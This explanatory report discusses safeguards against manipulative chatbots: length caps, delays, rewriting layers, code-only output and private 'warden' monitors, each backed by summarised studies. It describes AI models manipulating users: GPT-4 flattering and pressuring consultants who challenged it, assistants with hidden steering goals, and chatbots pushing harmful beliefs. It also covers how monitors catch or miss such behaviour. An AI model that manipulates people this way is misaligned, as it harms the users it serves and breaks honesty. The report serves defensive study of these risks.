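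A short text can also be persuasive. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared full conversations with a single 200-word message. The conversations were 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the single message had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between single messages and conversations, although it had only twelve results to compare. Neither finding suggests that persuasion rises in proportion to the amount of text.

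*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) examined how conversations with chatbots shifted people's value priorities, and found that the number of words a person received did not predict the size of the shift. But the variation in length came mainly from using three chatbots that also differed in other ways, and a shift in values is a different outcome from agreement with a policy. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) controlled length directly by limiting how much text a model could generate, and found that longer arguments persuaded more. However, it studied persuasion between AI agents, so its results may not apply to people.

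Delaying replies is a plausible safeguard because it gives readers time to think of objections. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied only the wait before a reply began to appear. They assigned 240 people to waits of 2, 9 or 20 seconds while they used GPT-4o for tasks such as brainstorming or improving an email to a friend. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies as more thoughtful (6.09 and 6.11 on a seven-point scale) than people who waited 2 seconds (5.76). Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

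The experiment did not measure persuasion, but it gives little evidence that people think critically while they wait. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question. A pause could make a sales pitch more persuasive by making it seem well considered. At 20 seconds, some people were already wondering whether their internet connection had failed, and 92 seconds is much longer.

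Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-framed delays helped people tell good AI advice from bad. They suggest giving users something to do during the pause, such as answering "What would you expect the answer to include?" If the user must respond before going on, this becomes cognitive forcing, and any benefit may come from the question instead of the wait. A saver who had to write down what she wanted from an account before seeing the recommendation would have a standard to judge it by, which she wouldn't get from waiting at a blank screen.

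The case for capping the length of replies is therefore stronger than the case for capping their speed. There is experimental evidence that less detailed replies persuade people less, and a mechanism that fits this evidence. There is no comparable evidence for an unexplained delay, and there is some reason to fear that it would backfire.

### Five to ten months later

A safeguard matters more if the influence it prevents would have lasted. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone who had taken part in their four experiments to answer the same questions again. The median gap was ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those with the canvassers. Earlier follow-ups of persuasive AI conversations had stopped at one or two months.

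The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk substantially but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not. But in the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than the control group. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it. Still, the lasting effect on opinions is unlikely to come only from participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

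In the follow-up, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the slower humans did. This removes one reason to expect a large benefit from slowing replies to give people time to reflect. Psychologists have found that opinions formed without careful thought tend to fade sooner, so if the AI's long, instant messages had worked by overwhelming people before they could object, its influence should have faded faster than the humans' did. Slowing replies could still have some benefit.

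Because the AI's advantage was much smaller after several months, a single conversation may matter less than how often people return. If the effects of capped and uncapped conversations fade at the same rate, the cap's same-day reduction of 4.2 points will shrink too. It is unknown whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. A length cap does not restrict the number of conversations, which limits on total time are meant to address.

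### What the user loses

With a 92-second wait for each reply, a user would spend about nine minutes waiting in a six-turn conversation, the typical length in these experiments, and more than fifteen minutes in a ten-turn one. Shorter replies save less reading time than the waiting adds. At 240 words a minute, six normal replies take a little over seven minutes to read, and six capped ones take about a minute and a half. Overall, the user would get less than a fifth of the text and spend about three minutes longer on it.

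Participants in a paid experiment will put up with slow replies, but customers can go elsewhere. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people talked to animated characters that answered at different speeds. Most said they would use the fastest system, and they rejected the slowest. A company that voluntarily slowed its chatbot would probably lose users to faster competitors, and the delay would no longer protect those users.

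Tan and colleagues warn that an artificial delay can also mislead users, who may mistake it for computation and think the model has reasoned more carefully than it has. That would be deception even if the company meant well. A message such as "We pause before financial recommendations so that you have time to think" would avoid the deception.

Shorter replies give users less information. The 11.8-point drop in how much people felt they had learned is an imperfect measure of this loss, since false claims can produce the same feeling. The results of Wu and colleagues show the loss more clearly. In their fact-checking task, the AI's answer was always correct, and the share of participants who judged a claim correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read it. A safeguard that made those replies less persuasive would have left more people with their original mistakes.

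A word limit also lets whoever instructs the model choose what to cut. In 55 words, the comparison website could give the fund's average return and an encouraging remark but omit the withdrawal penalty and the years of losses. Every remaining statement may still be true. The bookshop chatbots already steered people this way, by describing the unsponsored books briefly and without enthusiasm. A length cap would give a company that stands to earn a commission a respectable reason to leave out the drawbacks. The saver could ask about them only if she knew they existed. Rewriting a reply in neutral wording would at least aim to keep the facts while changing the tone.

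The evidence for a cap is also weaker for decisions about money. The donation experiment had no group with capped replies, so nobody knows whether shorter messages would have reduced giving. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the AI's effects on opinions were unrelated to its effects on behaviour, and in which conversations packed with information did less to produce political action. If the number of facts people read isn't why they donate or invest, a cap that reduces that number may not protect their savings.

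### Short replies by default or by choice

Companies already decide how much their chatbots write. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the median first reply was 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini. A company could shorten its replies from the top of that range to the bottom without users seeing the change as a restriction. Halving the length would remove less than a fifth of the persuasive effect, according to the rough projection from claim density, so shorter replies would offer modest protection at best.

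A setting for short replies would let users decide whether to limit length. Many people prefer brief answers, and those who choose them can still ask for more when a decision is important. But a persuasive chatbot can prompt them to ask. A 55-word reply that ends with "Would you like to know why most savers choose the fund?" may lead to five more replies, and the user will then have read as much sales talk as they would have without the setting. The comparison website could prevent this by limiting the total number of words in the conversation, but the saver might then reach the limit before asking about the penalty.

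For financial advice, a better design would limit sales arguments but exempt the facts a customer needs to decide, such as fees, risks and withdrawal terms. Software would then have to distinguish between the two, which would remove the main advantage of a length cap, that it works without anyone judging a reply's content.

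## Rewriting replies or restricting their form

A rewriting layer passes every reply to a second model, which restates it in plain language before the user reads it. The price-comparison website could keep its chatbot, and the saver would see only the second model's version. Unlike a length cap, this should remove the sales talk and keep the facts. Because the second model restates every reply, it doesn't have to identify the manipulative ones, as a filter does. A company can also restrict the form of replies without a second model, for instance by turning off voice or returning a calculator instead of advice.

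### From avoiding chatbots to rewriting their replies

In 2025, a user of LessWrong, a forum where many posts discuss the risks of advanced AI, urged readers to minimise their direct use of chatbots. The author believed that chatbots could already induce psychosis in an unknown share of users, and expected superhuman persuasion within the decade. The author's grandparents had publicly committed to not buying a timeshare, but bought one after accepting a free holiday that required them to spend a few hours in a room with a salesman. The author concluded that a skilled talker gains more influence over people the longer they listen, even if they have resolved not to give in.

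One reader found the case reasonably compelling but could hardly imagine giving up chatbots because they are so useful. That is a reason to look for protections that let people keep using them. Others doubted that chatbots intend any harm. A model that matches users' moods and tells them what they want to hear could feed a delusion without trying to, and a company has little to gain from making its customers ill. The author acknowledged that the evidence for intent was weak. But a safeguard against persuasion doesn't depend on the chatbot's own intent, since the comparison website can supply the motive through its system prompt.

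Another user replied with several safeguards, including limits on interaction, text-only output, tools that produce code or formal proofs instead of ordinary language, and "plausibly" the rewriting of outputs by a weaker model. A weaker model should be less capable of subtle persuasion, and its rewording may disrupt whatever the stronger model had built into the phrasing.

A longer list on the same forum, written mainly for AI companies that test new models, develops the idea. The weaker model could rewrite replies only at first, or only when there are signs of manipulation. It could also paraphrase the user's messages, so that the stronger model receives less information about the person. The company should not train the stronger model on feedback from users who read the rewritten replies, presumably because the model could then learn which kinds of persuasion survive rewriting. The list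 assumes that neither people nor software can easily detect manipulation, an assumption its author considered only 45% likely.

### A sales pitch in neutral words

Suppose the fund charges for early withdrawals and lost money in two of the last ten years, both more than five years ago. The table shows an invented sales reply to the saver, sentence by sentence, and a version that a second model might write if told to remove persuasive language and keep the content.

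| Original reply | Neutral rewrite | What went and what stayed |
|---|---|---|
| "What a smart question! You clearly know how to handle money." | (deleted) | The flattery went. |
| "The savings account pays a miserable 4%." | "The savings account pays 4% a year." | The loaded word went. The reply still doesn't mention that the rate is fixed. |
| "Our fund has soared by 9% a year for five years." | "The fund has returned an average of 9% a year over the past five years." | "Soared" went. The choice of period still leaves out both years of losses. |
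| "Take your money out whenever you like, free of charge." | "Withdrawals are free at any time." | The false claim stayed. |
| "Every day you wait is costing you money." | (deleted) | The urgency went. |
| "Put the whole £5,000 into the fund." | "The fund is the better choice for the £5,000." | The command became a judgement, but the recommendation stayed. |

The saver is under somewhat less pressure but still doesn't know about the losses or the withdrawal charge. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) divides persuasive techniques into six groups: manipulative wording, attacks on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction and calls. The rewrite deals mainly with manipulative wording, which covers loaded, confusing or exaggerated language. It still simplifies the decision by comparing the products only on their returns. The second model's exact instructions also matter,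 because telling it to paraphrase is not enough to make a reply neutral. One of the paper's prompts asks a model to paraphrase a persuasive text and keep it just as persuasive.

Missing facts are the most serious problem, because a rewriter that sees only the finished text cannot restore what the first model left out. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI advisers to politicians, suggests that an AI can often persuade without explicit lies by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. A politician who asks such an AI for the evidence against its claim may receive only the weakest counterarguments. The essay presents this as an impression and does not test it, but the sales reply shows how it could happen.

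Deadlines are difficult for a different reason. If the chatbot writes that an offer closes tonight, the rewriter has no way to check whether this is sales pressure or useful information. If it deletes a real deadline, the saver could miss a better rate. Rewording a false deadline as "The offer closes today" leaves it false, and the calm tone may make it more believable.

### Whether neutral wording persuades less

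Nobody appears to have published a trial of a rewriting layer in a consumer chatbot. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed the tone of an AI's replies and measured how people responded.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make 20 judgements each. From a short profile, participants judged either whether a student had passed a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They all saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The three versions were similar in length and reading level, but GPT-4o wrote each one separately, so the reasons could differ as well as the tone.

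The wording made no significant difference to how often people judged correctly. But people followed the AI's prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Neutral text can therefore influence people. In an exploratory analysis, much of the added reliance came from cases in which the AI was wrong.

Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. If so, a rewriter that removed the exaggeration from a crude sales pitch could make it more effective. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and another result suggests that removing persuasion helps users. Of the 160 people who saw a neutral explanation or none, 49 judged more accurately than the AI, compared with 37 of the 160 who saw a persuasive one, though this difference was not statistically significant either. Participants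 also learned after each judgement whether they had been right, whereas the saver may have to wait three years to find out.

Two experiments on false beliefs also suggest that tone matters less than content. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with an AI that argued against it using facts and evidence. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI used a human-like conversational tone. Belief fell significantly, with no significant difference between the versions. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of such conversations with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. Neither experiment tested a rewriter, but both are consistent with the earlier finding that claim density correlates closely with persuasion. A rewriter that kept every claim would probably keep much of the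 persuasive effect.

The bookshop experiment seems more encouraging, since far fewer people chose a sponsored book when using the neutral chatbot than when using the persuasive one. But the persuasive chatbot also gave different information about the books, and a rewriter would have kept that information.

### How GPT-4 answered consultants who challenged it

A user who distrusts a recommendation can question it, but the model may respond with more persuasion. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for MIT's business school, describes a study by researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick. They tracked 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. Stackpole (2026),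 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate the model's output, so the larger figure may include others who did the task.

The harder the consultants pushed, the more intensely GPT-4 defended its answer. It first added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. When they pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change the conclusion. If they still objected, it also made claims about its credibility, gave further logical arguments and tried to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Unlike sycophancy, it involved flattering the consultants without giving in to their objections.

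Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, criticises the study because it used a model from 2023 and a business problem that may have no correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor, which is a fair objection to treating every defence as manipulation. If GPT-4's recommendation was sound, giving more evidence for it was rational persuasion. Flattery and a show of openness are harder to justify, because they make the recommendation more attractive without making it better supported. The study recorded the model's tactics but did not compare persuasive replies with neutral ones, so it can't show how much a rewriter would have helped.

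A rewriter could remove the apologies and flattery, but it would probably leave in the statistics that GPT-4 first responded with. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes the model giving users so much unrequested data and analysis that it could overwhelm their judgement. The same figures might be just as overwhelming in a neutral tone.

Walsh relays advice that individual users should ask for neutral, academic replies instead of confident, narrative ones, and check facts outside the chat. Asking for neutral replies is free and needs no second model, but the request goes to the same model that produces the persuasive replies. On the comparison website, it would compete with the company's system prompt. Checking outside the chat fills the largest gap in the worked example. If the saver opened the fund's official terms, she would find the withdrawal charge however the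 chatbot had described it.

### What second models can already rewrite

Automatic rewriting works reasonably well for other purposes. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the reports that AI agents give after carrying out tasks, to make them usable for the reader. The share of reports that failed the researchers' test fell from 52% to 36%, and the rewrites contained fewer errors and omissions. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, failures fell from 72% to 47%. In a smaller sample, five people who did not know which version they were reading confirmed the overall improvement.

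This shows that a second model can improve a reply after the first has written it, but not that the reply becomes less persuasive. A clearer reply might persuade more. Unlike the rewriter in the worked example, this one received the user's request and a record of the agent's work, so it could replace a vague reference with the information itself. The comparison website could give its rewriter the official terms of both products and tell it to correct any claims that contradict them. The rewriter could then replace "Withdrawals are free at any time" with the actual charge. It would then be checking the advice as well as changing the tone, so its own mistakes would matter more.

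In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote comments from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. It had to make each one more receptive to the other person's view without changing the comment's judgement. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then checked that each rewrite blamed the same person about as strongly as the original.

A similar check could detect when a rewriter accidentally changed "choose the fund" to "choose the savings account". But it would pass the neutral sales pitch, because the recommendation is the same, and it would miss errors in the supporting facts, such as a changed interest rate. To catch those errors, the website would need to compare each figure and condition with the original reply, and preferably with the product terms.

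### Delay, errors and a flatter tone

Rewriting makes the user wait for two models. Chatbots usually show a reply while they are still writing it, but a rewriter that needs the whole reply can't begin until the first model has finished. If each takes five seconds, the finished text arrives after ten. Rewriting one sentence at a time would be faster, but the second model would then rewrite each sentence without access to later sentences that might qualify it. The company also has to pay for the extra computing.

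A rewriter can introduce errors into an accurate reply. For example, it might change "you may lose money if you withdraw early" to "you will lose money if you withdraw early", which turns a possible loss into a certain one. A rewriter told to write plainly can easily make such changes, and the user would have no reason to suspect them. A weaker rewriter may be less persuasive, but it is also more likely to misunderstand a complicated condition.

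Strong language is sometimes appropriate. A rewriter should not turn "Do not take these two medicines together" into "These medicines may interact". People who have just lost money to a fraudster may need reassurance before they can follow instructions about contacting their bank. A rewriter could exempt emergencies and emotional conversations, but it would have to recognise them, and it would leave persuasion in place in some of the conversations where people are most vulnerable. The receptive rewrites of forum comments show that a reply's tone can be changed without making it colder. A company could ask the second model to keep the kindness and remove the pressure, although models may not always be able to separate the two.

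Neutral language can also hide the signs that make users suspicious. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied how people perceive dark patterns in chatbots. Whether people recognised these patterns often depended on cues in the conversation, such as exaggerated agreement and biased framing, and people sometimes took such behaviour for ordinary help. In the worked example, "What a smart question!" might have warned the saver that she was reading a sales pitch, and the neutral version removes that warning. A button that shows the original would let users see its tone, but it would also expose them to the persuasive wording.

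The second model also has its own habits and preferences. For instance, it has to choose between calling the fund's withdrawal charge a "penalty" or a "fee", and neither word is perfectly neutral. On political subjects, such choices can favour one side. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had three models rewrite people's texts with ordinary requests, such as to improve clarity or fluency, to examine what they change when nobody asks for a particular style. A company that put one rewriter behind all its chatbots would give that model's choices of wording to every user, and could also tell the rewriter to favour the fund.

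Users could avoid that conflict of interest by choosing the rewriter themselves. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, and it improved replies from other companies' closed models. A rewriter outside the seller's control would still have its own slant, but it would not be run by a company that profits from the sale.

### Text without voice, and tools that return code

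Turning off voice and video is easier than rewriting replies, and software can enforce it without judging what a reply means. A warm voice, a pause or a worried tone makes a chatbot seem more human. Text has fewer such cues, and users can reread a sentence or compare two figures at their own pace. The longer LessWrong list therefore recommends that people testing a new model start with text, then add images, audio and video in that order.

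Text alone is also persuasive, however. The AI that moved people's opinions by about 14 percentage points did so in typed conversations, so a ban on voice would not reduce that influence. To justify the ban, a company would need evidence that speech adds to the effect. The ban would also make the chatbot harder to use for people who can't read a screen easily or whose hands are busy. A setting that lets users turn voice off would avoid that problem, but would protect only those who chose it.

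A restriction to code or formal proofs removes much more. Software can force a model to follow a grammar, a set of rules for which symbols may come next, so that it can produce only a valid program or proof. The saver wouldn't receive flattery or a recommendation. She might instead get a small calculator based on this formula:

final amount = £5,000 × (1 + yearly return)³

After three years, she would have £5,624 with a return of 4% a year, £6,475 with 9%, and £4,287 with a loss of 5% a year. She can try each figure to see how much the decision depends on the fund's future return. The calculator does not predict that return, and she would need to add any fees and withdrawal charges.

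Code can also steer people. If the calculator opens with the fund's return set at 9%, many savers may never change it, and the model has then promoted the fund through a default setting. Programs can also contain comments in ordinary language, unless the grammar forbids them. Formal proofs have a similar weakness, since a computer can check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but not that the assumptions fit the saver's situation. Many questions people bring to chatbots, such as whether to leave a job or how to talk to a sick parent, have no useful answer in code.

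## A second model that privately advises the user

A company can give the user a warden, a second model that watches the conversation and advises the user through private notes. The warden does not rewrite, restrict or block any messages.

Users may need a warden because they can mistake manipulation for help. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants rated the advisers as helpful. In the research by Shi and colleagues, some users became suspicious only when the manipulation interfered with getting the answer they wanted.

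### How one turn works

The main test of a warden comes from *LLM Wardens*, a May 2026 preprint by Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues. People made decisions with the help of an AI assistant that sometimes had a hidden goal. In each turn, the assistant wrote a message to the user. The warden then read the visible conversation and either sent the user a private note or stayed silent. The user chose how to reply, and made the final decision after the last turn.

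The warden has no access to the assistant's private reasoning, and the assistant can't see the notes. The warden needs no special training; the researchers used an ordinary model with about a page of instructions. It was supposed to write a note when it found clear manipulation tactics (such as false urgency or guilt), suspicious claims, growing pressure after the user resisted, or attempts to get around normal procedures. It was supposed to stay silent if a request was routine, the user was coping well, or its concern was speculative. Each note rated the risk as medium or high and gave a two- or three-sentence warning with one concrete action.

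On the price-comparison website, the warden might send the saver a note saying that the chatbot has quoted the fund's returns for only the last five years, and that she should ask for ten years of returns and the withdrawal terms. To write this note, the warden needs some reason to suspect that these facts are missing. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) found that models were generally good at identifying manipulation in answers to objective questions, but could not do so without the source material. So the saver's warden would probably need the official terms of both products as well as the conversation.

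### Four decisions with and without a warden

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people online, with an average age of just under 30. Each person made four decisions, two with a manipulative assistant and two with an honest one, and did not know which was which. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the others had none. The manipulative assistant ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden ran on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

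Users made the decision that the assistant was steering them toward in 65.4% of manipulative conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one.

| Decision | What the manipulative assistant wanted | Reduction with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 pp (not significant) |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home directory, to build a simple website | 39 pp |
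| Business strategy | A bold plan that the data suggested might pay less | 38 pp |
| Investment | A worse fund with a high fee for the broker | 45 pp |

The hiring result is hard to interpret because the groups were small. If they were equal in size, each had about 30 manipulative conversations about hiring, which gives a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 25 points. The data are therefore consistent with both no effect and a reduction as large as in the other three decisions. A warden may also help less with hiring because a bad argument for a candidate can look much like a good one, while a request to read every personal file on a computer is obviously excessive.

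The 65.4% counts every decision that matched the hidden goal, including any by people who might have chosen the bold plan or the expensive fund anyway. Nobody in the study decided without an assistant, so it is unknown how many people the assistant talked into a bad choice. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the groups with and without a warden, but the warden may have talked some people out of an option they liked for their own reasons.

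The reduction is much larger than the 5.7-point reduction in the bookshop experiment, where people saw a sponsorship label and a warning. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison. However, the label told shoppers only that the seller had an interest in the book, while the warden could point to a particular argument as the user was reading it.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) also found that specific warnings had a large effect. In their experiment, 488 people in the US asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, for example about managing money. For about half of them, the interface tagged manipulative replies, and they could open a tag to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. On a 0–100 scale, people without the tags moved 15.3 points towards the harmful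 belief, while people with them moved 3.3 points.

A real warden could not copy that design, because the tags came from the chatbot itself. The researchers had it choose a tactic before writing each reply, and their interface displayed that choice. They had first tried a separate model that read only the conversation, but it barely agreed with human annotators (agreement scores of 0.010 to 0.106, where 1 is perfect). The 12-point reduction therefore shows what warnings might achieve if detection were nearly perfect. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment provides no evidence about false positives.

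### Weak and strong wardens

Wachowiak and colleagues built COAX-Bench to compare more wardens than they could test on people. In this benchmark, language models also play the users. In one of its 14 scenarios, a sales representative pushes a charity to buy a premium subscription it doesn't need. In another, an impostor asks for classified files. The researchers ran 16,212 simulated conversations, varying the models and the personalities of the simulated users.

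In the main comparison, the manipulative assistant was the strongest model in its family and the simulated user was the weakest. Manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one. A weak warden, no more capable than the simulated user, reduced the rate to 13.5%, a mid-range warden to 12.8%, and a warden as capable as the manipulative assistant to 10.8%. The strongest wardens did significantly better than the weakest, but the weakest still achieved almost 90% of the strongest wardens' reduction. If this holds for people, a cheap model could protect users from a much more capable one.

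Another test gives reason for doubt. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on invented conversations between a renter and someone offering a home, of which 240 were scams and 60 were honest. The models read each conversation a few messages at a time and could let it continue, ask for verification, warn the renter or stop the exchange. The last three counted as interventions.

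| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened in honest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Llama, one of the two small models, intervened more often in honest cases than in scams, and Qwen never intervened. Claude did far better than the others, but it named the wrong problem in 36 of the 231 scams where it intervened. A renter told to check the agent's identity may miss that the payment link is fake.

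Xu and colleagues recorded whether a model gave a warning, while COAX-Bench recorded what a simulated user decided afterwards. A weak warden can do well on the COAX-Bench measure if simulated users act on almost any warning they receive.

### Why simulated users are poor stand-ins for people

When Wachowiak and colleagues ran the four decisions from the human study with models in place of people, the models followed the warden's notes extremely closely when the assistant was manipulative, whereas people may skim a note, disagree with it or resent it. The models were also harder to manipulate than people. No single model predicted human behaviour well, partly because each tended to make the same decision every time. Averaging over several models helped, but many differences remained. The researchers therefore recommend the benchmark for comparing wardens, but not for estimating how easily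 people can be manipulated.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, found a different error using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a model the start of a real conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Real customers said "not now" and stopped replying, whereas simulated customers asked about the price. Chen attributes this to training that rewards models for being helpful and engaged. Telling the model that it could lose interest didn't solve the problem, because it then became too reluctant when simulating customers who had bought.

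*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) likewise found that simulated customers were too polite and cooperative. Customer-service agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

Simulated users were thus too resistant in one setting and too cooperative in others, so researchers can't correct the results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Comparisons between simulated groups can also mislead because, as *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues, the differences between them may not be causal. In COAX-Bench, for example, the instructions for simulated users with a warden mentioned a security adviser. That phrase alone may have led the model to play a more cautious person before any note arrived.

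### When honest advice looks like steering

The warden also sent notes about honest assistants. In the human study, an honest assistant succeeded if the user made the appropriate decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate. The success rate fell by an average of 8.6 percentage points when a warden was present, with the largest drops in hiring and investment.

In hiring, the warden too often treated an ordinary discussion of trade-offs as an attempt to steer the user. After one participant said they preferred a candidate called Jordan, the honest consultant mentioned some drawbacks. The warden told the participant that the consultant was "introducing new doubts about your chosen candidate" to overturn the decision. But a good adviser should raise doubts at that point, while the user can still change their mind.

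The warden's investment notes contradicted each other. When a manipulative broker pushed a fund called Harbor, the warden told the user to stick with Anchor, the fund with the higher expected return. In another conversation, an honest broker recommended Anchor, and the warden warned that the broker was "consistently emphasizing Anchor" and asking leading questions. Both brokers kept returning to one fund, so the warden could have told them apart only by checking whether the recommendation was right.

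Its instructions made this mistake more likely. Pressure that grows when someone resists is a reasonable sign of manipulation, but an honest adviser can produce the same pattern by repeating a correct point to a doubtful client. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the honest broker was using rational persuasion if the reasons were sound.

Some of the decisions that counted against the honest assistants were not bad ones. When an honest coding assistant asked to read a website folder, the warden flagged the request as too broad. Users rarely refused outright. They typically offered to upload the one file the assistant needed or paste in the text, which may have been safer. In the business decision, the warden moved people towards the better plan even when the assistant was honest.

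In the simulations, the warden sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about manipulative assistants as about honest ones, but fewer medium-risk notes. Showing users only the high-risk notes might therefore reduce false positives, although nobody has tested this with people.

The second model could also wait until the user asks for advice. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who could request a second opinion on an AI's recommendation relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but not when it was right. This happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. The researchers suspect that people asked for more second opinions on tasks where the AI was wrong. If the AI is a skilled manipulator, users may see no reason to ask.

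### How common manipulation has to be

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how many conversations are manipulative. If *p* is that share, a warden prevents *p* × 35.0% of all conversations from ending as a manipulator wanted, and spoils (1 − *p*) × 8.6% of them by turning people away from good advice. It breaks even when the two are equally important overall:

*p* × 35.0 × importance of a prevented manipulation = (1 − *p*) × 8.6 × importance of a spoiled honest decision

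If both kinds of decision matter equally, the break-even share is 8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6), or about 20%. The table gives results for 1,000 conversations. Its last column shows how heavily a prevented manipulation must be weighted, relative to a spoiled honest decision, for the warden to break even.

| Manipulative conversations | Manipulations prevented | Honest decisions spoiled | Importance ratio needed |
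|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 85.1 | 24.3 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 81.7 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 77.4 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 70.0 | 68.8 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 175.0 | 43.0 | 0.2 |

At 1%, the warden spoils about 24 honest decisions for each manipulation it prevents. That could still be worthwhile if the manipulation would have cost someone their savings and the spoiled decisions were about which headphones to buy.

The calculation's biggest assumption is that the study's rates apply to other people, models and decisions. It also assumes that every manipulative assistant is as determined as the one in the study, and that every success lost with an honest assistant was a real loss, which is doubtful for the website folder. It leaves out the time people spend reading notes, their loss of privacy and the value of knowing that someone tried to manipulate them.

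With about 120 honest conversations in each group, the 8.6-point drop in success with honest assistants has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points, depending on how often those assistants succeeded. The warden would break even when about 5% of conversations were manipulative if the true drop were 2 points, and when about a third were if it were 17 points. The simulations were less favourable than the human study. In them, success with honest assistants fell by 14.8 points and manipulation by 22.3, so the break-even share was about 40%.

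People may also respond differently to warnings when manipulation is rare. Half of the conversations in the study were manipulative, so participants with a warden had good reason to take its notes seriously. If only one conversation in a hundred were manipulative, most notes could be false alarms, and users might learn to ignore them. The warden would then spoil fewer decisions in honest conversations but also prevent fewer manipulations.

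These figures are a reason to use wardens selectively. If a comparison website tells its chatbot to favour the fund, that instruction applies to every saver who asks, and the share of manipulative conversations could be far above 20%. For a general-purpose chatbot that mostly helps with recipes and spreadsheets, the share may be well below 1%. A warden could be off for those conversations and on for large payments or access to personal files, where a mistake is serious and hard to undo.

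### Leaving the decision to the user

A warden restricts the user less than a filter or a length cap does. The saver can still read every reply, continue the conversation and buy the fund. She can ignore a wrong note, but she would never find out that a filter had wrongly removed a good argument. This freedom is the main attraction of advice without blocking, but it also limits the protection. In the human study, three in ten manipulative conversations still ended with the outcome the assistant was promoting.

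Some people recognise manipulation and follow the advice anyway. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the disclosures damaged the chatbot's reputation for honesty and good intentions more than they reduced people's intention to act on its advice. About 40% of messages from users who received disclosures showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% confronted the chatbot about its motives. The researchers also worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. A warden could have this effect without sending a note, if users took its silence as approval. When a user is about to send money to a fraudster, it may be better to end the conversation than to keep advising them.

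### Whether the advice or its mere presence helps

The human study compared people who had a warden with people who had none, so it can't show whether participants benefited from what the notes said, from receiving any alert at all, or from knowing that something was watching the assistant. If the mere presence of a warden were enough, a permanent reminder to be careful could replace the second model.

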